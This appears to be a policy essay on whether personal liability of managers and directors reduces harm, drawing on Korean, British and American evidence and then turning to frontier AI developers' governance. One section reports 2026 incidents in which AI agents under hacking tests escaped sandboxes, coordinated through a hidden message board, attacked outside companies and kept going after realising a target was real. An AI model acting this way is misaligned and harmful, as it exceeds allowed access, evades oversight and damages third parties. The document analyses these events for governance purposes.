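The company can solve this more simply by no longer cutting the bonus of a manager who runs the checks. This works if somebody can see whether the checks took place and if the company wants them. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) study how corporate governance and law enforcement interact when deterrence falls short and misconduct is profitable. If shareholders profit from wrongful refusals even after the fines, they have no reason to make the head of claims stop, and a personal penalty may then be the only effective deterrent.

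Prison is expensive because the state pays for it and the prisoner stops working. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about pollution, treat it as a second-best tool for when a person has too little money for a fine to matter or the law caps fines too low. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, says that lawsuits and pay arrangements have a limited effect on managers, which is one reason people turn to criminal law. He also points out that managers can cause crime through the culture they create, without committing any themselves.

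### How the threat can backfire

Liability can make it costly to look for problems. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses this effect for companies. Suppose a company's staff break a rule 100 times a year, regulators discover 10% of the breaches, and the company pays $1 million for each one discovered. It expects to pay $10 million a year. It then sets up a monitoring programme that prevents 40 breaches, but the programme's records help regulators discover 25% of the remaining 60. The company now expects to pay $15 million a year, despite having fewer breaches.

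Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer rules that reduce the fine for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. If such companies paid 40% of the normal fine in the example, they would owe $6 million, and monitoring would pay for itself. Hamdani and Klement similarly conclude that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm, such as an auditor, can discourage monitoring for misconduct.

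For individual managers too, the effect of liability depends on what the law punishes. A rule that punishes only managers who knew of a breach rewards those who avoid finding out. Delaware's liability for ignoring warnings has this weakness, and its liability for having no oversight system only partly corrects it. A rule that punishes failure to take reasonable steps can make managers who avoid finding out liable too. But managers can respond by producing documents that show they took steps, without reducing the risk.

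Personal liability can also make managers too cautious, since they bear the loss if a project goes wrong but receive little of the gain if it goes well. Suppose an AI tool would save a company $2 million a year but carry a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 million in harm. The company should approve it, because it is worth $1.8 million a year on average. But a manager who would get a $20,000 bonus for approving it and face a 1% chance of personally losing $5 million would refuse. Staff might then use a similar tool without telling anyone.

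Finally, personal liability may lead good candidates to decline board seats. William Allen gave that reason for making liability so hard to establish in *Caremark*, and there is some evidence for it from India, which increased independent directors' personal liability. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that the change made people less willing to serve. It is harder to tell whether those who stayed away were better or worse than those who replaced them.

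### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

South Korea has gone furthest in making chief executives answer for harm they did not know about. In 2021, work accidents killed 4.31 of every 100,000 insured workers there, compared with 1.46 in fifteen European Union countries in 2018 (Kang, 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). Courts had mostly punished plant managers, although chief executives decided how much to spend on safety.

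South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (English translation, Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2021) requires the person who runs a company to set up and operate a safety and health management system. If somebody dies because they did not, they face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), and the company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won. The Act resembles the Delaware rule that can make directors liable for having no oversight system, except that the penalty can be prison rather than damages. According to the research institute of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (2025), lawmakers took the idea that each company should design a system to suit its own workplace from Britain's corporate manslaughter law.

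The Act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and for large construction projects, and two years later for workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. Park, Woo and Lee used this gap in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* to test whether deaths and injuries fell further where the Act applied than where it did not yet apply. They found no statistically significant reduction in either in national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023, but rates of occupational disease did fall significantly in construction.

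Two years is a short time for companies to rebuild their safety systems, as the law requires. Smaller employers also knew that the law would later apply to them and may have prepared early, which would make the difference between the two groups smaller than the law's true effect. The study is therefore good evidence against a large, immediate effect but weak evidence against a modest or slow one.

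The National Assembly Research Service, which advises the Korean parliament, reviewed the Act in August 2025 and concluded that it had not met its goals. In Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*, the head of the service reports that deaths fell significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. Those workplaces had been under the Act for the shortest time, which makes it harder to credit the Act for the fall.

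More recent figures look better. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the labour ministry's count for the first nine months of each year:

| January to September | Deaths | Change | Workplaces under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | | 50 or more employees |
| 2023 | 459 | −10.0% | 50 or more employees |
| 2024 | 443 | −3.5% | 5 or more employees |
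| 2025 | 457 | +3.2% | 5 or more employees |
| 2026 | 366 | −19.9% | 5 or more employees |

The ministry's count begins in the year the Act took effect, so the earlier trend has to come from Kang's figures. The comparison is rough because those figures cover a somewhat different set of deaths. The death rate among insured workers fell from 15.56 per 100,000 in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, or about 6% a year, without any such law. From 2022 to 2025 the ministry's count fell by less than 4% a year. Deaths were already declining before the Act, and they seem to have declined more slowly in the three years after it.

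Chance accounts for some of the movement. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a drop as large as the one in 2023 would occur about one year in twenty. Kim Ji-hwan (2024) reported that the government would not credit the Act when it announced a 7.1% fall for the whole of that year.

The 2026 drop in deaths is too big to be chance. But chief executives' liability did not change that year, and Xinhua attributes the drop to stricter government inspections and stronger safety efforts at workplaces. Deaths fell by 28.6% in construction and rose by 10.9% in manufacturing, where a single factory fire killed 14 people. Construction had been in a slump, and Bizhankook raises the possibility that this partly explains the fall in deaths on building sites. The Act may have contributed, since companies appointed more safety officers, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other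 factors.

### Why the Korean threat may have been weak

Courts have imposed light sentences under the Act despite its severe maximum penalty. The research service examined all 1,252 cases and found 73% still under investigation. Courts had suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, and the average fine was 72.8 million won, about 1.5% of the maximum for a company after a death. Among 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026).

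SeAH Besteel, a steelmaker, is a discouraging example. Five workers died at its Gunsan factory after the Act took effect, four of them within ten months. On 24 November 2026 a court gave the former chief executive two years in prison, suspended for three (Kim Dong-wook, 2026). The former factory manager, whom prosecutors had charged under an older safety law, received the same sentence.

Supporters of tougher sentences can fairly argue that Korea's law shows little about the effect of a credible threat, because it almost never sends anyone to prison. Yet a suspended sentence still means an investigation, a trial and a criminal conviction, which few executives would dismiss. If fear alone prevented accidents, some effect should have appeared by 2025.

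Managers' control over workers may matter more than their fear of liability. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, used game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to one another's choices, to show that heavier liability for managers does not guarantee fewer accidents. The outcome also depends on how much control managers have over what workers do, because an executive who cannot influence workers' conduct gains nothing by worrying about it.

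Prosecutors also treat control as the test of who is responsible. According to Asia Business Daily, appointing a chief safety officer does not protect a chief executive who still approves the safety budget. Those who keep their distance do seem to be protected. The newspaper reported that Sampyo Industries had a separate chief executive with his own safety organisation and budget, and that the court found no evidence that the chairman had intervened enough to prevent the chief executive from doing his job. A cautious owner could conclude that it is safer to stay out of safety decisions.

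Korean companies also responded with paperwork. Staff at building sites described preparing "bulletproof documents" for the boss (Asia Business Daily, *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*). The theory of defensive behaviour predicts this, but the critics quoted in the article do not show how much safety work the documents displaced. Asia Business Daily also reports research by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo, which found that the Act may discourage companies from long-term environmental, social and governance investment.

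On 1 October 2026, parliament approved fines of up to 5% of operating profit for companies whose safety breaches kill three or more workers in a year (Kim Min-ji, 2026). The fines apply from late April 2027 (Lee Tae-hyung, 2026). Once they are in force alongside managers' personal liability, it will be even harder to tell which of the two works.

### Bankers who married at the right time

The best evidence that personal financial risk changes behaviour comes from American banking after the Civil War. Under the old marriage law, a wife's property largely passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that protected her property from his debts, but couples who had married before the change did not benefit in the same way. Two bankers in the same state could therefore run similar banks but have very different amounts to lose.

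*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks from 1867 to 1880. Some bank managers had less personal liability because they had married after a law took effect. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest for the bankers whose liability had shrunk most, as one would expect if liability were the cause.

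Wedding dates give a better comparison than most, because few people choose one with bank regulation in mind. But bankers who married later were probably younger on average, and younger managers may take more risks anyway. Age is a less convincing explanation, though, because the effect was stronger among those with the most protected property, and age alone would not produce that pattern.

Koudijs and colleagues also tested whether the more exposed bankers refused good business. They checked which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, a new technology with a high initial cost. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the bankers had married before or after the law. In this setting, greater liability seems to have prevented bad loans without preventing useful ones. In a summary for Stanford's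 business school, Waikar (2018) concludes that banks are better off when managers are liable for bad investments.

The bankers' liability was quite unlike a modern director's. They could lose their household's wealth to the bank's debts, whether or not anyone proved fault, and they had no insurer to pay instead. They also made or supervised the loans themselves.

### American laws that protected directors

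Delaware's 1986 law on exculpation clauses should have been a good test of removing liability, since within a few years it ended directors' liability for carelessness at most large companies. But researchers mainly studied share prices. *The Relevance of the Duty of Care Standard in Corporate Governance* (Bradley and Schipani, 1989) found a negative effect on prices, while *The Elimination of Director Liability and Stockholder Returns* (Janjigian and Bolster, 1990) found no significant reaction. Share prices reflect what investors expected the change to do, not whether directors prepared less carefully for meetings.

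Nevada went further in 2001, protecting officers as well as directors unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that Nevada companies then lost value relative to others. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies registered there were 30 to 40% more likely to publish accounts they later had to correct. Barzuza and Smith think this is mostly because companies whose insiders want protection move to Nevada, so the figure does not show that weaker liability made anyone careless.

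A third group of studies uses universal demand laws, which 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005. These laws require shareholders to ask the board to sue before starting a derivative suit, even if they believe asking would be futile. Delaware never adopted one. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare companies that had just gained protection with companies that had not.

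Ian Appel (2019), in *Governance by Litigation*, found that companies adopted more provisions shielding managers from shareholders after states passed laws making it harder for shareholders to sue on a company's behalf. Lin, Liu and Manso (2021), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies also produced more patents after such laws. Both results make sense if the threat of lawsuits discourages managers from serving their own interests and also from taking risks on new ideas.

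However, both depend on the laws having reduced the threat of derivative suits. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* and found little sign that the laws had reduced such suits. If they are right, something else caused the changes that the other studies measured. Appel had reported a fall in suits, so the disagreement is over whether they fell, and further studies built on the same laws will not settle it.

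### What British regulators found

Britain's regulators have evaluated the Senior Managers and Certification Regime mainly by asking the people under it. The PRA surveyed firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95% said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. A year earlier, the FCA found in a review of the banks that firms took the regime seriously but often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

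The 95% approval rate is weak evidence that the regime changed what managers do, because the firms were answering their own regulator and few would tell the PRA that its flagship reform had not worked. The evaluation also had no comparison group, since the regime covered every bank from the same day in 2016, and it did not measure whether banks broke fewer rules or harmed fewer customers.

Firms can more easily report on the regime's administrative effects, such as clearer lines of responsibility and better records of who decided what. These changes would help a regulator investigating an unapproved AI agent. But clear responsibility did not prevent the failed migration at TSB, for which Carlos Abarca was answerable.

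### Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

Two American cases tested how managers react when another manager is prosecuted. Joe Sullivan was chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber when he learned, in November 2016, that hackers had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was then investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency about ten days before.

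Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its reward programme for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements stating, falsely, that they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC or the public until a new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

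The case against Tim Brown, the head of information security at SolarWinds, ended differently. Russian hackers had corrupted the software company's updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Brown for fraud, alleging that they had told investors and customers that security was strong while Brown's internal presentations described serious weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. A claim over a security statement on the company's website survived, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025, and Brown paid the agency nothing.

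Many security chiefs were worried about personal liability long before either case ended. In Proofpoint's *Voice of the CISO* survey for 2024, 66% of security chiefs worldwide said they were concerned about it, and 72% said they would not join a company that did not offer them directors' and officers' insurance or similar cover. In a survey for BlackFog published the same year, 70% said that stories of security chiefs facing personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. About 41% thought their board now took security more seriously, but only 10% had received more money for it. Both companies sell security products, and neither asked whether security had improved.

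These reactions fit the theory's more pessimistic predictions. People wanted insurance, which weakens the deterrent, and some thought about leaving. Security executives who supported SolarWinds in court warned that the SEC's case would discourage staff from describing weaknesses candidly in writing. That concern is serious because the SEC used Brown's presentations as evidence against him, and they were the kind of internal warning that a reporting system needs.

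Sullivan's conviction gives an honest manager much less to fear. A jury convicted him of hiding a breach from an agency that was investigating his company, and neither he nor Brown was charged merely for failing to keep hackers out. A security chief who finds the insurer's claims agent and reports it is in a very different position. The chief would be quite close to Sullivan's position after shutting the agent down, deleting its records and letting the company tell the state regulator that people had reviewed every refusal.

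### Board practice after Blue Bell

No study appears to have measured whether boards changed their practice because of the 2019 Blue Bell ruling. Shiman writes that boards did change, and Stuhlmiller and Mammarella think they may have, but these are lawyers' impressions. Boeing's board did set up a safety committee in August 2019, but it was responding to the 737 MAX crashes, so this doesn't show how boards that only read about the ruling reacted.

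Researchers could study the effect of Blue Bell, which binds companies registered in Delaware, by comparing makers of food, drugs and aircraft registered there with similar companies registered elsewhere. Public filings list board committees, so researchers could count how many companies in each group created a safety committee before and after the June 2019 ruling. However, courts in other states often follow Delaware, which would shrink the difference, and the pandemic put health on boards' agendas less than a year after the ruling.

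Counting new committees would also not prove that anyone was safer. Korean companies appointed safety officers and wrote documents, but deaths did not clearly fall early on.

### Where the studies agree and clash

Personal liability reliably changes what managers write down, whom they appoint and what insurance they ask for, with examples from Korean employers, British banks and American security chiefs. There is much less evidence that it reduces harm. The New England study is the only one here that links a clear difference in personal liability to large differences in losses, and its bankers faced liability that was automatic, uninsured and large enough to ruin a family.

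The evidence is mixed on whether personal liability makes managers too cautious. Bankers with more exposure to liability did not hold back investment in steam power, but the research on universal demand laws links weaker shareholder litigation to more patents, and the Korean research on investment also suggests that liability can make managers too cautious. I suspect the effect depends on who gains from the risk. A banker with a large stake in the bank shares in the profit from a good loan, while a salaried executive gets little from a successful patent and could lose a job over a failed one. None of the studies tests this conjecture.

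Unapproved AI is closer to the Korean case than to the New England one. The New England bankers knew which loans they were making, so the threat of liability could lead them to choose better ones. Executives don't choose the AI agents that teams connect in secret. Like Korean chief executives, they choose only how much to spend on prevention and detection, and the Korean evidence gives little reason to expect that choice to reduce harm quickly.

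Unapproved AI may be an even harder case for personal liability than workplace deaths. When a worker dies, the authorities find out, so a Korean executive gains little by staying ignorant. Wrongly refused insurance claims can go unnoticed for months, and may come to light through the company's own search. Arlen and Kraakman's problem is therefore more serious here than in a factory, because a manager who does not look may never be held responsible.

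Whether the law punishes a failure to look then becomes important, but the size of the threat still limits what it can do. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an unapproved agent is doing serious harm in a British manager's area, a 20% chance that the regulator would discover it and punish the manager for not looking, and a fine of $100,000, roughly what Abarca paid:

0.05 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $1,000

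A manager who earns $400,000 a year makes more than that in a day. If the finding would also end the manager's career, worth another $1 million, the figure rises to $11,000, which might justify a week of attention. The 20% is a high estimate, given how few senior managers regulators have sanctioned. On these assumptions, almost all of the incentive comes from the threat to the manager's career. An employer can create much of that incentive itself by tying promotion and bonuses to whether managers searched, and by not punishing those who report what they find.

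## Personal liability and the release of frontier models

When an insurer overlooks an unapproved AI agent, most of the people harmed are its own policyholders. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can harm people who have never dealt with them. In 2026 several of these companies found that models they were testing had broken into outsiders' computer systems without anyone's approval. Whether personal liability would make these companies more careful depends partly on who can block a model's release and whom those people answer to.

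### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a committee of part-time directors has that power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI took this form in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for the change.

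OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained an "effective approval right" for the committee over the company's safety and security actions, a public report at least once a year, and quarterly access to senior staff. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, described the committee's role to the broadcaster LAist as "pretty active".

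The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony but doubts that the committee is independent enough. In September 2026 the group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

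Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that let it elect one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. However, the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published.

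Google and Meta have no comparable body. In October 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, removed civil and human rights from the duties of its board's Audit and Compliance Committee. SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, says this left no committee clearly responsible for civil and human rights risks, including those from AI. SHARE and two other investors proposed adding AI oversight to the committee's charter, for a shareholder vote in June 2026, and pointed out that Meta and Microsoft had already given the task to a board committee. The duties Alphabet removed concerned rights, not model safety, so the change is weaker evidence about its release decisions than SHARE implies. The proposal could not pass if Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, opposed it, because they hold a majority of the votes.

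### What the companies' own documents promise

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that sets out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%.

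| What the framework promises | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Risk governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% |

Anthropic's 75% for a risk officer reflects its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions. The scores measure promises, and the researchers warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Kolter's two delays, for example, are better evidence of what OpenAI does than its 90% score. But a low score still matters to directors, because if their company has never written down who tells the board about a dangerous model, they will find it harder to show that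 they tried to set up a reporting system.

### Models that broke out of their tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They usually switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see what the model can do without them. They put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and ask it to break into a practice target.

In one such test at OpenAI, called ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for the answers elsewhere. They got out of the sandbox through an unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software store, which they also used as a message board to share what they found. They then broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of its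 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' report make it possible to trace who knew what.

| 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others in the software store | Nobody, apparently |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
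| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to the agents | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store | Security staff, whose leaders did not know what the message board meant |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out of the rebuilt store and into Hugging Face | Nobody, apparently |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | No one yet links it to OpenAI |
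| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | Security staff, then senior leaders |

OpenAI had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it covered most of the company's internal coding agents. Nobody had applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

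In the incident most serious for its victim, a model extracted login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

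Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Axios reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes another.

These incidents resemble the case of an agent that has permission to summarise files but also closes them. Managers had approved a hacking test, but not an attack on a third party. They had also deliberately removed the model's safeguards, so they had more reason to expect trouble than managers at an insurer whose claims team secretly connects an agent.

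### What each board could have known

The directors have a fairly strong defence under Delaware's four-question test for oversight. It is not clear that any of the companies broke a law. American anti-hacking law mainly punishes intentional access to a computer without permission, and courts have not settled whether a developer intends what its model does against instructions. The insurer's case was simpler because state law required it to pay valid claims regardless of anyone's intent. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so this assessment may change.

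Shareholders could easily show that the risk was mission-critical. Confining a model that can hack to its test environment is about as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. But a claim that OpenAI's board had no reporting system would fail, because its committee reviewed models and delayed some of them. Anthropic's board receives reports on each model's capabilities and the company's safeguards against them, which would probably defeat such a claim too.

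The remaining basis for liability is ignored warnings. At OpenAI, the sighting in late May did not reach the leaders who dealt with the crash in July, and the on-call staff who saw the June alert decided what to do themselves. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this. If it did not, its members are in the same position as the directors in *Marchner*, whom the court would not hold liable for what they merely should have known. If someone told the committee that agents were reaching the internet and it let the tests continue, its members would be much more exposed to liability.

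Anthropic's directors had even less information, since no one at the company knew about the open connection until 23 July. They may have known generally that security was under strain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that this effort missed tests run by outside partners. After the 2026 Boeing ruling, a general risk that managers are working on is a yellow flag at most.

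Directors also have to allow for first reports being wrong. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. In September it withdrew much of that account after finding that one model had carried on despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. A director who relied on the July account in good faith would have legal protection but would have underestimated the problem.

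Directors will find the next break-in harder to defend because every board at a frontier developer now knows that test environments leak, that models will attack real companies through the gap, and that outside partners' settings need checking. If a similar incident happens in 2027, shareholders will be able to point to a warning that closely matches the harm, and the directors' defense will depend on what they did in the meantime. OpenAI has put its safety committee in charge of the review (OpenAI, 2026), and both companies paused some tests and training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's pause may be the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

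Under a British-style senior manager regime, one executive at each company would face closer scrutiny. The person responsible for testing at OpenAI would have to explain why the monitoring software covered everyday coding but not the most dangerous experiments. The equivalent person at Anthropic would be in much the same position as Carlos Abarca at TSB, having relied on a supplier's arrangements without checking them. Anthropic concedes that it had depended largely on a single layer of defence.

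A derivative suit must be brought by someone who already held shares at the time of the incident, but OpenAI's nonprofit directors could also face a suit from Delaware's attorney general. The attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of any Delaware nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general could therefore take the directors to court for neglecting the nonprofit's mission, which an ordinary member of the public could not do. No attorney general appears to have brought such a case over an AI developer.

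### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a breach. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. Developers must pass reports from this channel to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

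New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require similar frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

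None of the three appears to make a director or executive personally liable. The duties and fines fall on the developer, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered. SB 53 could still lead to director liability indirectly. A developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, which would supply the illegality missing from the SolarWinds shareholders' claim. A director who reads in a quarterly report that staff think the company is breaking its framework also has the knowledge that an ignored-warnings claim requires. Quarterly reports would have been too slow for OpenAI, though, where less than two months passed between the agents' first message and the attack on Hugging Face.

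Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also encourages them to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older framework. Under the older one, OpenAI will work with outside testers, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The new one also applies largely to models released outside the company, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

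### How personal liability could help

Directors and executives have limited attention, and personal liability would give them a reason to devote more of it to containment. Extending OpenAI's monitoring software to its hacking tests would have used computing power and engineers' time that other teams wanted. An executive who expected to be personally liable for an escape would have been more likely to insist on that monitoring. The same applies to the nonprofit's committee, whose members have other jobs and, as far as outsiders can tell, no staff of their own.

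Liability could also improve the information that reaches senior leaders. The team that noticed the agents in late May had no clear rule on whom to warn. OpenAI has since written rules on who must respond and who can stop a test. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI made these changes after a public embarrassment, but an executive who could be punished for not having been told would have had a reason to make them earlier.

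When a model is due for release, an executive who thinks it needs another month of testing has to argue against colleagues with sales targets and investors to satisfy. Saying "I would be breaking the law if I signed this" ends that argument in a way that saying "I am worried" does not. Kolter's testimony weakens this point a little, since his committee delayed models without any threat of liability and without resistance. But his committee has a contractual right to say no, and Google's and Meta's frameworks describe no such body.

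### Why it could fail

Directors owe their duties to the company, which does not necessarily lose money when it harms outsiders. If a release earns a developer $5 billion and causes $10 billion of damage to people who cannot prove which model was responsible, the company has lost nothing and a derivative suit has nothing to recover. Organizing as a public benefit corporation does not fix this. Under Delaware law, such a corporation's directors owe no duty to the public on account of its interest in the stated benefit. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to make directors weigh that benefit. The main exception is OpenAI's nonprofit, which an attorney general oversees.

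Founder control is another weakness. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so a director who blocked a release could lose their seat at the next annual meeting. But directors who depend on a founder cannot judge impartially whether the company should sue him, which makes it easier for a shareholder to sue on the company's behalf without the board's consent.

A cautious director may also achieve little. If one developer holds back a model for three months and a rival releases an equally capable one, the public faces much the same risk and the cautious company loses customers. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors are doing, and that Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. A law covering every American developer would only partly solve the problem, because OpenAI expects models that anyone can download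 and run to reach similar abilities soon. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for developers to slow down together.

Liability might even make releases more dangerous. Developers remove safeguards in hacking tests to learn the worst a model can do. A manager who could be ruined if a model escaped during such a test could avoid that by running fewer or gentler tests and releasing the model knowing less about it. A rule that applied only to releases would tempt managers to keep powerful models inside the company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that developers may already use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

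### Harm that nobody could pay for

The deepest difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $10,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

A director who owns $20 million cannot lose more than that, so even if a court were certain to find the director liable and no insurer paid, the director's expected loss would be

0.001 × $20,000,000 = $20,000

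The director therefore bears 0.2% of the expected harm. The gap grows as the harm becomes rarer and larger. In every row of the table, the expected harm is $10 million and the company is worth $500 billion.

| Possible harm | Chance | Director's expected loss | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $200,000 | $10 million |
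| $10 billion | 0.1% | $20,000 | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.001% | $200 | $5 million |

For most of this range, the company has the right incentive but the director does not, which is an argument for making the company liable and letting it discipline its own people. In the last row, even the company could not pay for the damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment has little effect on someone who cannot pay it.

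Suppose another month of testing would halve the 0.1% risk. The extra testing is worth $5 million to the public but only $10,000 to the director. If the director also owns $10 million of the company's shares and the delay would lower the share price by 1%, waiting would cost the director $100,000. A director who considered only their own finances would therefore release the model without the extra testing.

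The law can avoid this problem by fining a director for approving a release without the test, whether or not a disaster follows. If the fine were $1 million and a regulator had a 25% chance of discovering the violation, the expected fine would be $250,000. That is more than the $100,000, and the director could pay the full fine. The rule would deter directors from skipping the test however large the possible harm is.

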